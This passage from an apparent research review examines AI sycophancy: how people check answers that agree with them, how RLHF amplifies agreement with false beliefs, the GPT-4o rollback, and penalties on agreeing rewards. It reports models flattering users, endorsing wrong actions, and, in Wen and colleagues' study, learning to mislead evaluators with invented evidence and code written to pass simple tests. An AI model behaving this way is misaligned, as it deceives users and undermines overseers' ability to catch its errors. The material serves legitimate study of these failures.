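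The conversations are also long and stick to one question. A paid rater typically judges an output and moves on, so the simulation is a better fit for an engineer who works with the same AI agent for weeks. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimate by Fanous and colleagues that $\pi$ is 50% to 70% for a range of leading models. That may be too high for this purpose, because Batista and Griffiths report from the same study that models behaved sycophantically in 58.2% of cases but switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in only 14.7%.

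Real users may also discount flattery better than the basic simulation assumes. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions across 30 tasks, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot, which gave 63% more arguments for their leaning than against it. Yet people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had chatted than if they hadn't, and answers to questions with a correct solution became more accurate. A chatbot told to be more sycophantic narrowed the gap less, but didn't widen it.

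Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, so it misleads them mainly when there is more than they are used to. Consistent with this, people who used AI less than once a week moved less towards the other side. This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary sycophancy usually makes people more extreme. But it is compatible with the simulations, where informed users also did well on average and the concern was about the few who didn't. The experiment also measured people's decisions after a short chat, not whether they noticed particular errors.

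### When the checking rule itself rewards echoing

These examples all take the model's behaviour as given. Cheng and Reshidi ask what a company would want its model to do if users checked surprising answers more often than unsurprising ones. In their theory, the company wants the model to look as accurate in the user's field as its advertisements claim, and gains nothing directly from agreement. Each check tends to reveal that the model is less accurate than advertised. The company therefore does best to shift some answers towards what the user already believes, because users check those answers less. In one illustration, users check up to a quarter of surprising answers and hardly any unsurprising ones, and the company's best policy is to shift about 85% of the model's assessments towards the user's view. The sensible habit in the worked example could therefore encourage companies to make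 their models echo users, which would make the habit useless.

Their theory also implies that checking agreement less is sensible only in some cases. In the theory, the answers are numerical estimates, and the user doesn't know how accurate the model is. An accurate model has better evidence and so departs further from what the user expected, so a surprising answer is more likely to come from an accurate model. A rational user would then check surprising answers less, unless the harm from a mistake rose quickly enough with the surprise. In the worked example, by contrast, the overseer knew how accurate the model was, and disagreement could only make an error more likely.

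Checking every answer equally often would remove the reward for echoing, but in this theory it wouldn't make the model honest. The company would then do best to exaggerate, because bold answers look like those of a more accurate model.

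## How closely people check an AI that agrees with them

The worked examples in the previous section assume that people check an AI's answer less when they already agree with it. Health Education England's *Cognitive biases and appropriate confidence in AI assisted CRDM* warns clinicians against uncritically accepting information from an AI when it fits their intuition, and against dismissing a recommendation without due consideration when it doesn't. Experiments on AI advice support some of this, but most recorded whether people accepted the advice, trusted the AI or liked it. Any of these can rise while people check just as carefully as before.

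### Professionals with AI advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on how people in public administration use predictions. Participants made decisions about schoolteachers after seeing a prediction of the teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than the expert, showing no sign of automation bias. The second, with 904 people, gave the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence.

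Selective adherence did not appear in the third experiment, which used 1,345 civil servants. The experiment took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to police childcare benefits, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. So far, the evidence for selective adherence doesn't come from officials. It also concerns which advice people followed, not how closely they examined it, and the advice matched a stereotype that individual participants may not have believed.

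Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, gave mental health professionals and psychology students written cases, with assessments and triage recommendations from a mock AI system. Participants trusted the AI more, and were more inclined to accept its recommendation, when it matched their own initial diagnosis. Those who claimed greater expertise were more sceptical of recommendations that differed from their own judgment.

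A gap in acceptance between matching and non-matching recommendations is hard to interpret, because accepting a recommendation that matches your own diagnosis leaves the diagnosis unchanged. A psychologist who never looked at the AI's output would count as "accepting" every matching recommendation and none of the others. Someone who checked every recommendation perfectly would also accept more of the matching ones (95%, compared with 79% of the others, in the previous section's first example).

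Delegation goes further than acceptance because the person gives up the decision. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) deals with decisions such as the triage of critical casualties, where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer. As the title indicates, people were more willing to delegate to an AI that decided as they would, though that is hardly a mistake when no answer is correct.

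Cases in which the professional and the AI make the same error are more informative. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig et al., 2024) describes a study by Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections with help from an AI. When the AI confirmed a wrong diagnosis, almost none of the physicians revised it, and these cases made up two-thirds of all the errors in the study. Rosenbacke calls this false confirmation. It is unclear whether the AI's agreement stopped the physicians from revising their diagnoses, because they might have kept the same ones after a second look without advice.

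### Pathologists and a second opinion

Rosbach and colleagues looked for false confirmation among 28 pathology experts, most of them with at least 15 years of experience. The experts estimated by eye the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, a routine laboratory task on which experts often disagree. Each participant assessed 20 images alone, and again after a two-week break with an AI model's estimate alongside. The researchers used a real model, which detected cells very accurately on about half of the images and made realistic mistakes on the others.

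In assessments where the expert and the AI erred in the same direction, each extra percentage point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's figure was associated with an extra 0.61 points between the final estimate and the AI's figure. This could happen without any bias towards agreement, because an expert who always moved 39% of the way from their own figure to the AI's would produce the same slope. Rosbach and colleagues recognised this problem, so they also compared how much weight experts gave the AI when its figure was near their own and when it wasn't.

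| | AI within 15 points of the expert's first estimate | AI further away |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments analysed | 78 | 139 |
| Weight on the first estimate | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.87 | 3.24 |

They conclude that agreement led experts to rely on the AI. However, they analysed only assessments in which the expert's final estimate was still wrong by more than five points. For the left-hand column, they also required the expert's two estimates and the AI's estimate to be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true figure is 40%, the expert first says 50% and the AI gives 60%. If the expert then looks more carefully and settles on 40%, the case is excluded from the analysis. The weights therefore describe only errors that remained, and how often experts detected errors is still unknown.

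The study also had no group that assessed the images twice without the AI, so some of the movement between the two estimates may just be the experts' inconsistency. That would matter most when the AI's figure was only a few points away. The higher confidence may be reasonable if the AI's mistakes were independent of the experts'.

Experts made half of the assessments under a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias, but the slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56, while average reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55. They suggest that hurried experts follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so automation bias begins to displace confirmation bias.

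Two other studies they describe suggest how agreement might work. In one, people agreed more with an AI that made human-like errors than with an equally accurate AI whose errors were unlike human ones. If this holds for language models, which tend to choose the same wrong answers as students, overseers may be more comfortable with a model because it shares their mistakes. In the other study, participants decided whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19 to hospital. They used the AI's explanations to justify decisions they had already made, but didn't change their minds when an explanation contradicted them. So giving overseers a model's reasons won't necessarily get them to test its conclusion.

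### Telling confirmation bias from automation bias

A shared error can also survive because of automation bias, which occurs among experts. In another study that Rosbach and colleagues cite, experts identifying dividing cells failed to reject many false labels that researchers had planted. Romeo and Conti (2025) review this research in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* and consider the bias a critical challenge in healthcare, law and public administration.

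Researchers can separate the two biases by recording people's first answers, then randomly varying the AI's answer among people who gave the same one. Suppose raters all answer that the police make parents wait 24 hours. Some then see an AI give the same answer, and others see it give a different wrong answer, such as 48 hours. The raters started with the same belief and both AI answers are wrong, so agreement explains any difference in how closely they check. Presenting the same two answers as a person's work shows how much raters' checking depends on believing that an answer came from an AI.

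| What the rater sees after answering "24 hours" | If only automation bias is at work | If only confirmation bias is at work |
|---|---|---|
| "24 hours", from an AI | Little checking; keeps the error | Little checking; keeps the error |
| "48 hours", from an AI | Little checking; adopts the new error | More checking, or rejection without a check |
| "24 hours", from a person | More checking than for the AI | Little checking; keeps the error |
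| "48 hours", from a person | More checking than for the AI | More checking, or rejection without a check |

Both biases predict the same behaviour in the top row, the situation that physicians in Rosenbacke's study faced when the AI shared their mistake. Studies of false confirmation therefore need to test at least one of the other rows' situations to identify the cause.

The question must also have at least three possible answers. If it were a yes-or-no question, such as whether a waiting period exists, any AI that contradicted a mistaken rater would be right, and raters might treat the contradiction differently because it was true. An experimenter could instead use raters who were already right, but they probably know more about the subject, and that knowledge would also help them catch the AI's error.

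Some raters should reconsider the question without any advice, because people correct some of their mistakes unprompted. Researchers should also record raters' first answers well before showing them the AI's answer, since stating an answer may make people want to stick to it whatever the AI's answer is. Rosbach and colleagues call this commitment bias, and their two-week gap should have weakened it.

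Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's second experiment used part of this design. They varied both the source of the advice and whether it matched a stereotype, and only the match made a difference. The experiment would have been close to a direct test if it had also measured how closely participants checked the advice and recorded what each of them believed beforehand.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

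Many people ask chatbots about their own conduct, a subject on which they obviously want to be right. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also tested the models on posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided the poster was wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

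Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, participants imagined themselves as the poster in one of four such conflicts and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot over eight rounds. People who got supportive replies rated themselves more in the right than those who got critical ones, by 62%, 43% and 25% in the three experiments. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They rated the replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers give percentages, they also trusted the AI 6% to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

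The experiments therefore measured judgement, trust, liking and intention, but not scrutiny. Someone who examined a supportive reply closely and found it persuasive could give the same ratings as someone who skimmed it. The experiments also did not record participants' own verdicts before they saw the AI's. In the imagined conflicts, the reply may have created an opinion rather than confirmed one, so these results are more about welcome answers than about answers that match an existing belief. Those conflicts also included no supportive replies that the forum would have endorsed, so the results can't show whether participants were worse at telling good supportive replies from bad ones or applied a lower standard to all of them.

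In the second experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply, and others that an AI had. The first group trusted the writer more and rated the same text as better, but there was no significant difference between the groups in how far a supportive reply changed their judgement. If trust can change without a detectable change in influence, a trust rating is weak evidence of how carefully someone checked the reply. The result also counts against automation bias as the explanation, since participants preferred the supposed person to the AI.

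The two versions of the chatbot were also extremes. Cheng and colleagues told one to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". They had no neutral version, and they found that people often took neutral replies as support. The higher ratings might therefore reflect people's dislike of being condemned as much as their liking for agreement.

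*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides some evidence for this because it included an ordinary chatbot for comparison. It tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: one told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, one told to be strongly sycophantic, and the ordinary one, which had no special instructions. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with one of these versions. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. But they did not rate either sycophantic version significantly above the ordinary one.

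The ordinary version already tended to agree with users, though. On a benchmark where users state their opinions, the accuracy-first version agreed with them 54.8% of the time, the ordinary one 71.7% and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%. When a simulated user kept pushing back on factual questions, the accuracy-first version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic one 8.7%. People may therefore have seen no reason to prefer even more agreement. With only about 50 participants per version in each study, the researchers could also have missed modest differences.

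Opinions changed about as often in all four groups, although people who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the ordinary one. In the writing study, people expanded their drafts more after accuracy-first feedback than after mildly sycophantic feedback, but the final emails were no better. The longer revisions suggest extra effort, but people spent it on their writing, not on checking the AI.

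*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four models. Participants preferred chatbots that validated their views to ones that challenged them, and agreeable conversations made their attitudes more extreme and more certain. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people's enjoyment came from the validation, while the change in their attitudes came mainly from the one-sided facts that the chatbots presented. Whether someone enjoyed a conversation may therefore not show whether it misled them, since even a dry list of one-sided facts could do so.

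Rathje and colleagues also found that people tended to see the agreeable chatbots as unbiased, and Cheng and colleagues' participants called the supportive chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Readers who think a source is impartial have no motive to be suspicious of it, so they would plausibly check it less, but neither team measured whether they did.

### When agreement puts people off

Agreement can lower people's trust in an AI. In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), María Victoria Carro had one group answer factual questions with help from a chatbot designed to be sycophantic, while another group used ordinary ChatGPT. Participants had to use the chatbot at first and could then choose whether to continue. Those with the sycophantic version said they trusted it less and chose to keep using it less often. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), Sun and Wang found that the effect of agreement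 depended on how friendly the chatbot already was. Adapting its views to the user's made a friendly chatbot seem less genuine and lowered trust in it, but raised trust in a less friendly one.

These results suggest that obvious flattery makes people suspicious of a chatbot's motives, which is consistent with Conlon and Schwardmann's view that users expect some flattery and adjust for it. But an answer can agree with someone without flattering them. In the missing-person case, answer A doesn't compliment the rater and shows no sign of being tailored to their opinion. Sun and Wang's less friendly chatbot is closer to this case, and its agreement increased trust. Carro's participants could also verify the answers, so they could discover the sycophantic chatbot's mistakes.

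People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. Early research on decision aids concentrated on users who blindly followed a flawed system, but In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* argues that people also get less out of these tools than they could. This could happen if they distrust advice that contradicts their beliefs. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Nazaretsky and colleagues in which teachers were reluctant to accept an AI's predictions that contradicted what they believed about their students. The teachers may sometimes have been right, since they knew things about the students that the AI didn't. The pathologists don't seem to have dismissed the AI when its estimate was far from their own. They gave the two estimates similar weight (0.47 and 0.43), which would be sensible if both were about equally accurate.

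People sometimes give advice too little weight, which makes it harder to compare how they treat agreeing and disagreeing advice. If they accept 90% of agreeing answers and 50% of disagreeing ones, they may be too lax about the first, too harsh on the second, or both. To find out, experiments also need outputs on questions where the overseer has no opinion. Dawson and colleagues' card experiments similarly included rules in which people had no stake.

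### Recording the checking itself

The most direct evidence would come from recording what people do between reading an answer and accepting it. Rosbach and colleagues' software would have allowed this. Experts could zoom in on the tissue image and switch on coloured dots that marked the cells the AI had detected, so they could check, for example, whether it had counted inflammatory cells as tumour cells. But the published analysis covers estimates and confidence, not how often experts used these tools. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded how many participants ended their chats early, but those participants may have been satisfied with the answer or merely bored. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) presents measures of an AI's influence that go beyond whether the user agrees with it. These should improve on acceptance rates, though they still measure an effect of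 checking, or of failing to check, rather than the checking itself. In the number game that Batista and Griffiths used, for instance, people's confidence changed although they had no means of checking.

A simple experiment could measure scrutiny separately from the standard of evidence. All the raters would wrongly believe that people must wait 24 hours before reporting someone missing. Half would see an AI answer that agrees with them, and half would see one that says 48 hours, which is also wrong. Each answer would link to police advice that exposes the error, and software would record who opens the link.

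Suppose that 54% of raters catch the error when the answer disagrees with them, but only 18% do when it agrees. If 60% of the raters who disagree with the answer and 20% of those who agree open the link to the evidence, and 90% of those who open it in each group reject the answer, the whole difference is due to less scrutiny. But if 60% of both groups open the link, and only 30% of the agreeing raters who open it reject the answer, those raters check just as often and are harder to convince. A prominent reminder to follow the link might help in the first case, but it would do little in the second, where most agreeing raters who see the evidence keep their belief.

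## What raters' treatment of agreement does to a model trained on their choices

A reward model is trained on raters' choices without their reasons. One rater may pick an answer they agree with without checking it, another may check it but accept weak evidence, and a third may simply like its tone, but all three contribute the same data point. Training can turn even a slight preference for agreement in these choices into a large change in how the language model answers.

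### How a slight preference grows

Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare an answer that agrees with one that corrects it. The formula from the first section, which statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model, can be rearranged to give the difference between the two answers' scores. If $P$ is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, the difference is

$$r_{\text{agree}} - r_{\text{correct}} = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

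If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time, this reward gap is $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.405.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what the next stage of training does with such a gap. Developers want the model to earn high rewards but not to drift too far from its original behaviour, so they penalise drift. The ideal solution to this trade-off is

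$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_\beta$ is the trained model's, and $\beta$ is the strength of optimisation, which is higher when developers penalise drift less. Training therefore multiplies the ratio of agreeing to correcting answers by $e^{\beta \times \text{gap}}$. With a gap of 0.405 and a strength of 5, that factor is 7.6. If the original model agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, its ratio is 0.43. Training raises the ratio to 3.25, so the trained model agrees about 76% of the time. This calculation assumes that all agreeing answers earn the same reward, and that all correcting answers do too.

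| How often raters prefer the agreeing answer | Reward gap | Agreement at strength 1 | At strength 2 | At strength 5 | At strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −0.405 | 22% | 16% | 5% | 1% |
| 55% | 0.201 | 34% | 39% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 0.405 | 39% | 49% | 76% | 96% |

Human feedback doesn't have to make a model sycophantic. If raters prefer the correction 60% of the time, training at the same strength nearly eliminates agreement with the false belief. The result also depends on how often the model agreed before training. A model that started at 1% would reach only 7% under the conditions that took the other model to 76%.

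Shapira and colleagues prove, without assuming equal rewards, that agreement with a false belief grows exactly when the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is higher among the original model's agreeing answers than among its correcting ones. Under light optimisation, this usually means that agreement grows if the agreeing answers have the higher average reward, but the highest-scoring answers count for much more than the rest when optimisation is strong.

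Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers have a lower average reward than corrections. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten contains a blatant mistake, and raters reject it 99% of the time, but they prefer the other nine to the correction 60% of the time. The agreeing answers have a slightly lower average reward because a few heavy losses outweigh many narrow wins. Very light optimisation would reduce agreement a little, but at an optimisation strength of 5, agreement rises from 30% to about 75%, while the blatant mistakes almost disappear.

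Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Drawing more answers made the chosen one more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less likely on the rest.

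Correction earned a higher reward on most prompts, but the exceptions were common enough to matter. Rater bias may not explain them, since a reward model that can't identify the right answer may also score a confident falsehood too highly. The model also wrote its answers on instruction, so they may differ from the ones it would otherwise give.

### Does it matter who wrote the prompt?

Shapira and colleagues give two reasons why raters could favour agreement. Raters may like an answer that supports the user, even if they don't share the user's belief. Or they may hold the same false belief and so think that the agreeing answer is right. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that the bias is worst when raters judge replies to their own prompts, because the person who made the mistake then chooses between the answers.

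In an invented example, people who share a false belief prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If the prompt writers hold the belief and also judge the replies, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons. If other people judge the replies and 30% of them share the belief, it wins 45%, and training reduces agreement. If 60% of them share the belief, it wins 60%, as in the first worked case. The conjecture therefore predicts a larger difference between the two groups of raters for unusual beliefs than for popular ones such as the 24-hour rule.

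### What the preference data contain

The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Sharma and colleagues, who in 2023 analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. No single feature changed the probability that raters would prefer a response by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

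Training on such preferences had mixed effects. Some forms of sycophancy increased while Anthropic was training Claude 2 by reinforcement learning, but the model was already sycophantic when that stage began. In a separate test, using Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers made two forms of sycophancy less common. The reward model scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, but the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

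Sharma and colleagues' analysis of the preference data didn't separate agreement with false beliefs from agreement with true ones, which raters ought to reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) makes that distinction. An AI grader labelled each user claim as, for instance, valid, invalid or contested, and rated how agreeable each response was on a seven-point scale. For 92% of the 299 responses in a test set, the grader matched the majority verdict of three researchers on whether the response agreed inappropriately.

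They applied the grader to the HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment datasets. Chatbot Arena is a public website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. In Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, raters from five countries chose among four answers that a model had written to represent diverse values.

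Each gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one. For inappropriate agreement, the more agreeable response is the one that wrongly went along with a claim.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
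| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Gap in inappropriate agreement | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |
| Raters' preference for inappropriate agreement when only one response showed it | 58% | 55% | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. Preferred responses were also less likely to challenge a valid claim, so raters' apparent preference for agreement partly reflects a justified dislike of wrong corrections. These findings count against the idea that raters simply reward flattery. The exception is Chatbot Arena, where the preference was strongest for invalid moral claims. That figure may be imprecise, because the researchers report results for any category with more than 100 comparisons and don't say how many this one had.

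But a small gap in the data can still have a large effect on training. The gap in inappropriate agreement is small mainly because in 80% to 87% of comparisons, both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did. A reward model can't learn from those pairs to prefer one kind of response to the other. The last row of the table, calculated from the published percentages, leaves them out. In HH-RLHF, raters chose the inappropriately agreeing response in 58% of the remaining pairs, close to the 60% in the first worked case. A preference of that size, applied uniformly at a strength of 5, would raise agreement with false beliefs from 30% to 68%.

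This comparison is rough because the responses in a pair also differ in other ways, and the pooled percentage hides differences between prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on these datasets. Still, the data are compatible with the amplification that Shapira and colleagues describe, at least in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. In Community Alignment, raters were almost evenly split.

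### Do the differences support the conjecture?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the raters for HH-RLHF wrote messages to a model and chose between its replies. Chatbot Arena's users also vote on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, at least ten people rated each of more than 2,500 sets of responses, so most of those people can't have written the prompt. The gaps are larger in the two datasets in which people judged replies to their own prompts, as the conjecture predicts.

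However, Community Alignment differs in too many other ways for this to be a test. Its answers differ more in values than in accuracy, and its users made more claims about morality and themselves and fewer about facts. Language doesn't seem to explain its small gap, since the gap was only +0.7 among English conversations. Its raters also didn't always resist false claims. Among U.S. raters, the gap for invalid factual claims was +10.1, based on 375 comparisons.

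The conjecture also can't explain why the gap on invalid moral claims was +23.4 in Chatbot Arena but only +3.4 in HH-RLHF, since raters wrote the prompts in both. Perhaps HH-RLHF's paid workers, who had to think of something to ask, cared less about being right than people who brought a real quarrel to Chatbot Arena. A proper test would record what each prompt's author and several strangers believe, then have them all judge the same replies.

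None of these datasets records how carefully raters checked the responses. Bai and colleagues told their workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest responses, but didn't expect much fact-checking. Workers often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, an error they could have found with one click. Perhaps they checked agreeable and disagreeable responses equally little and chose the ones that sounded right. Without records of the searches raters ran or the links they opened, we can't tell whether a preference for agreement reflects less scrutiny, a lower standard of evidence or a sensible use of prior beliefs.

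### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

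Users who rate their own conversations are an extreme case of people judging replies to their own prompts. They chose the topic, often have a stake in the answer and can reward the model for taking their side. OpenAI acknowledges that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. But it changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and didn't publish an experiment that separated their effects. So the episode isn't clean evidence that thumbs-up ratings caused the change.

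An OpenAI model update shows how a review process can repeat the bias in the training signal. If people like being agreed with, a model that agrees too much will pass a trial that measures what they like. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, and they seemed to like it. Most of its other tests also looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about its tone than about sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users.

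OpenAI has since promised to treat problems of this kind as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. More broadly, as a model comes to agree with more false beliefs, its agreement gives overseers weaker evidence that they are right.

### When equal effort catches fewer errors

Training on human approval could also make errors harder to catch without making them more agreeable to the rater. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared how well people judged a model's answers before and after the model was trained this way. On one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. On the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge a program and could run it on their own test cases.

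People approved more of the trained models' outputs, but the outputs were hardly more accurate. When both versions of the model were wrong, people caught fewer of the errors after training. On the reading task, the detection rate fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with the other. On the programming task, it fell from 70% to 52%.

The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained models' answers. They used the full three minutes for both models' answers to the reading questions. They spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, against 540) and tried slightly more test cases. The trained models' errors were more convincing. On the reading task, the models supported wrong answers with better-chosen or invented evidence. On the programming task, the researchers had rewarded programs for passing two simple tests because they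 had found that people check programs this way. The trained model learned to write faulty programs that passed them.

Wen and colleagues showed that evaluators can catch a smaller share of errors without putting in less effort, so missed errors alone aren't enough to infer less scrutiny. The study didn't vary whether evaluators already agreed with an answer, so it doesn't show whether they miss more errors in answers they agree with.

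Later work casts doubt on how realistic the training was. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that passages in the reading task were cut so short that about 86–88% of examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model wasn't given the passage at all. The model being trained could therefore learn to give answers that sounded right, but could seldom learn to answer correctly.

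Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the two reading set-ups, using a newer model and the full passages, and the model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short. In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues say that such truncation is common, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

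The human results still show that people can miss more errors while working just as hard. But they came from a model that had little chance of earning its reward honestly, so they are weak evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. The concern is strongest where neither raters nor the reward model can check the facts. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on users' feedback has led deployed models to mislead people, but think that paid annotators' feedback may work differently.

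### AI judges can reward agreement too

Replacing human raters with an AI judge removes the raters' personal beliefs from the choice, and Shapira and colleagues say their results support such alternatives. But someone still has to tell the judge what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a Claude model write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. They didn't mention sycophancy, yet the rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

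They then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, separately under each of 40 rubrics. Each of the 20 values had one rubric that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. The models trained to pursue the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the models trained on the opposites and 37.9% for one trained with a neutral judge. The difference was small but appeared for all 20 values, and it grew from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 3 after 1,000.

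The researchers picked these values because they were likely to produce this result. When they chose 20 values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. So the experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can encourage sycophancy, not that most rubrics do. The neutral result also suggests that most of this small model's inappropriate agreement had other causes.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, placing a description of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points, with no change to the reward. A finished product's sycophancy therefore doesn't directly measure its raters' bias.

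### Paying the model less for agreeing

If raters' choices have given agreement too high a reward, developers can subtract the excess. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that prevents training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

$$r_{\text{corrected}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, A(x,y)\, F(x)$$

$A$ is 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't, $F$ is 1 if the user's belief is false and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. In the first worked case, a penalty of 0.405 cancels the reward gap but doesn't correct the sycophancy the model started with, so the model still agrees with the false belief 30% of the time after training.

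When rewards vary within each group, the right penalty depends on the strength of optimisation. In the example with the blatant mistakes, keeping agreement at 30% would require a penalty of 0.38 at a strength of 5. A developer who compared only average rewards would see no need for a penalty, because agreeing answers scored slightly lower.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, of all the models that meet their condition, this correction yields the one closest to what ordinary training would have produced. They haven't tested the correction in full training. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward made the selected answers less sycophantic, but how much of a model's usefulness the penalty preserves in practice is still unknown.

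Penalizing agreement requires detecting it, and agreement is not always explicit. An answer may avoid endorsing a belief but mention only the facts that support it. If the penalty is strong, a model may also learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

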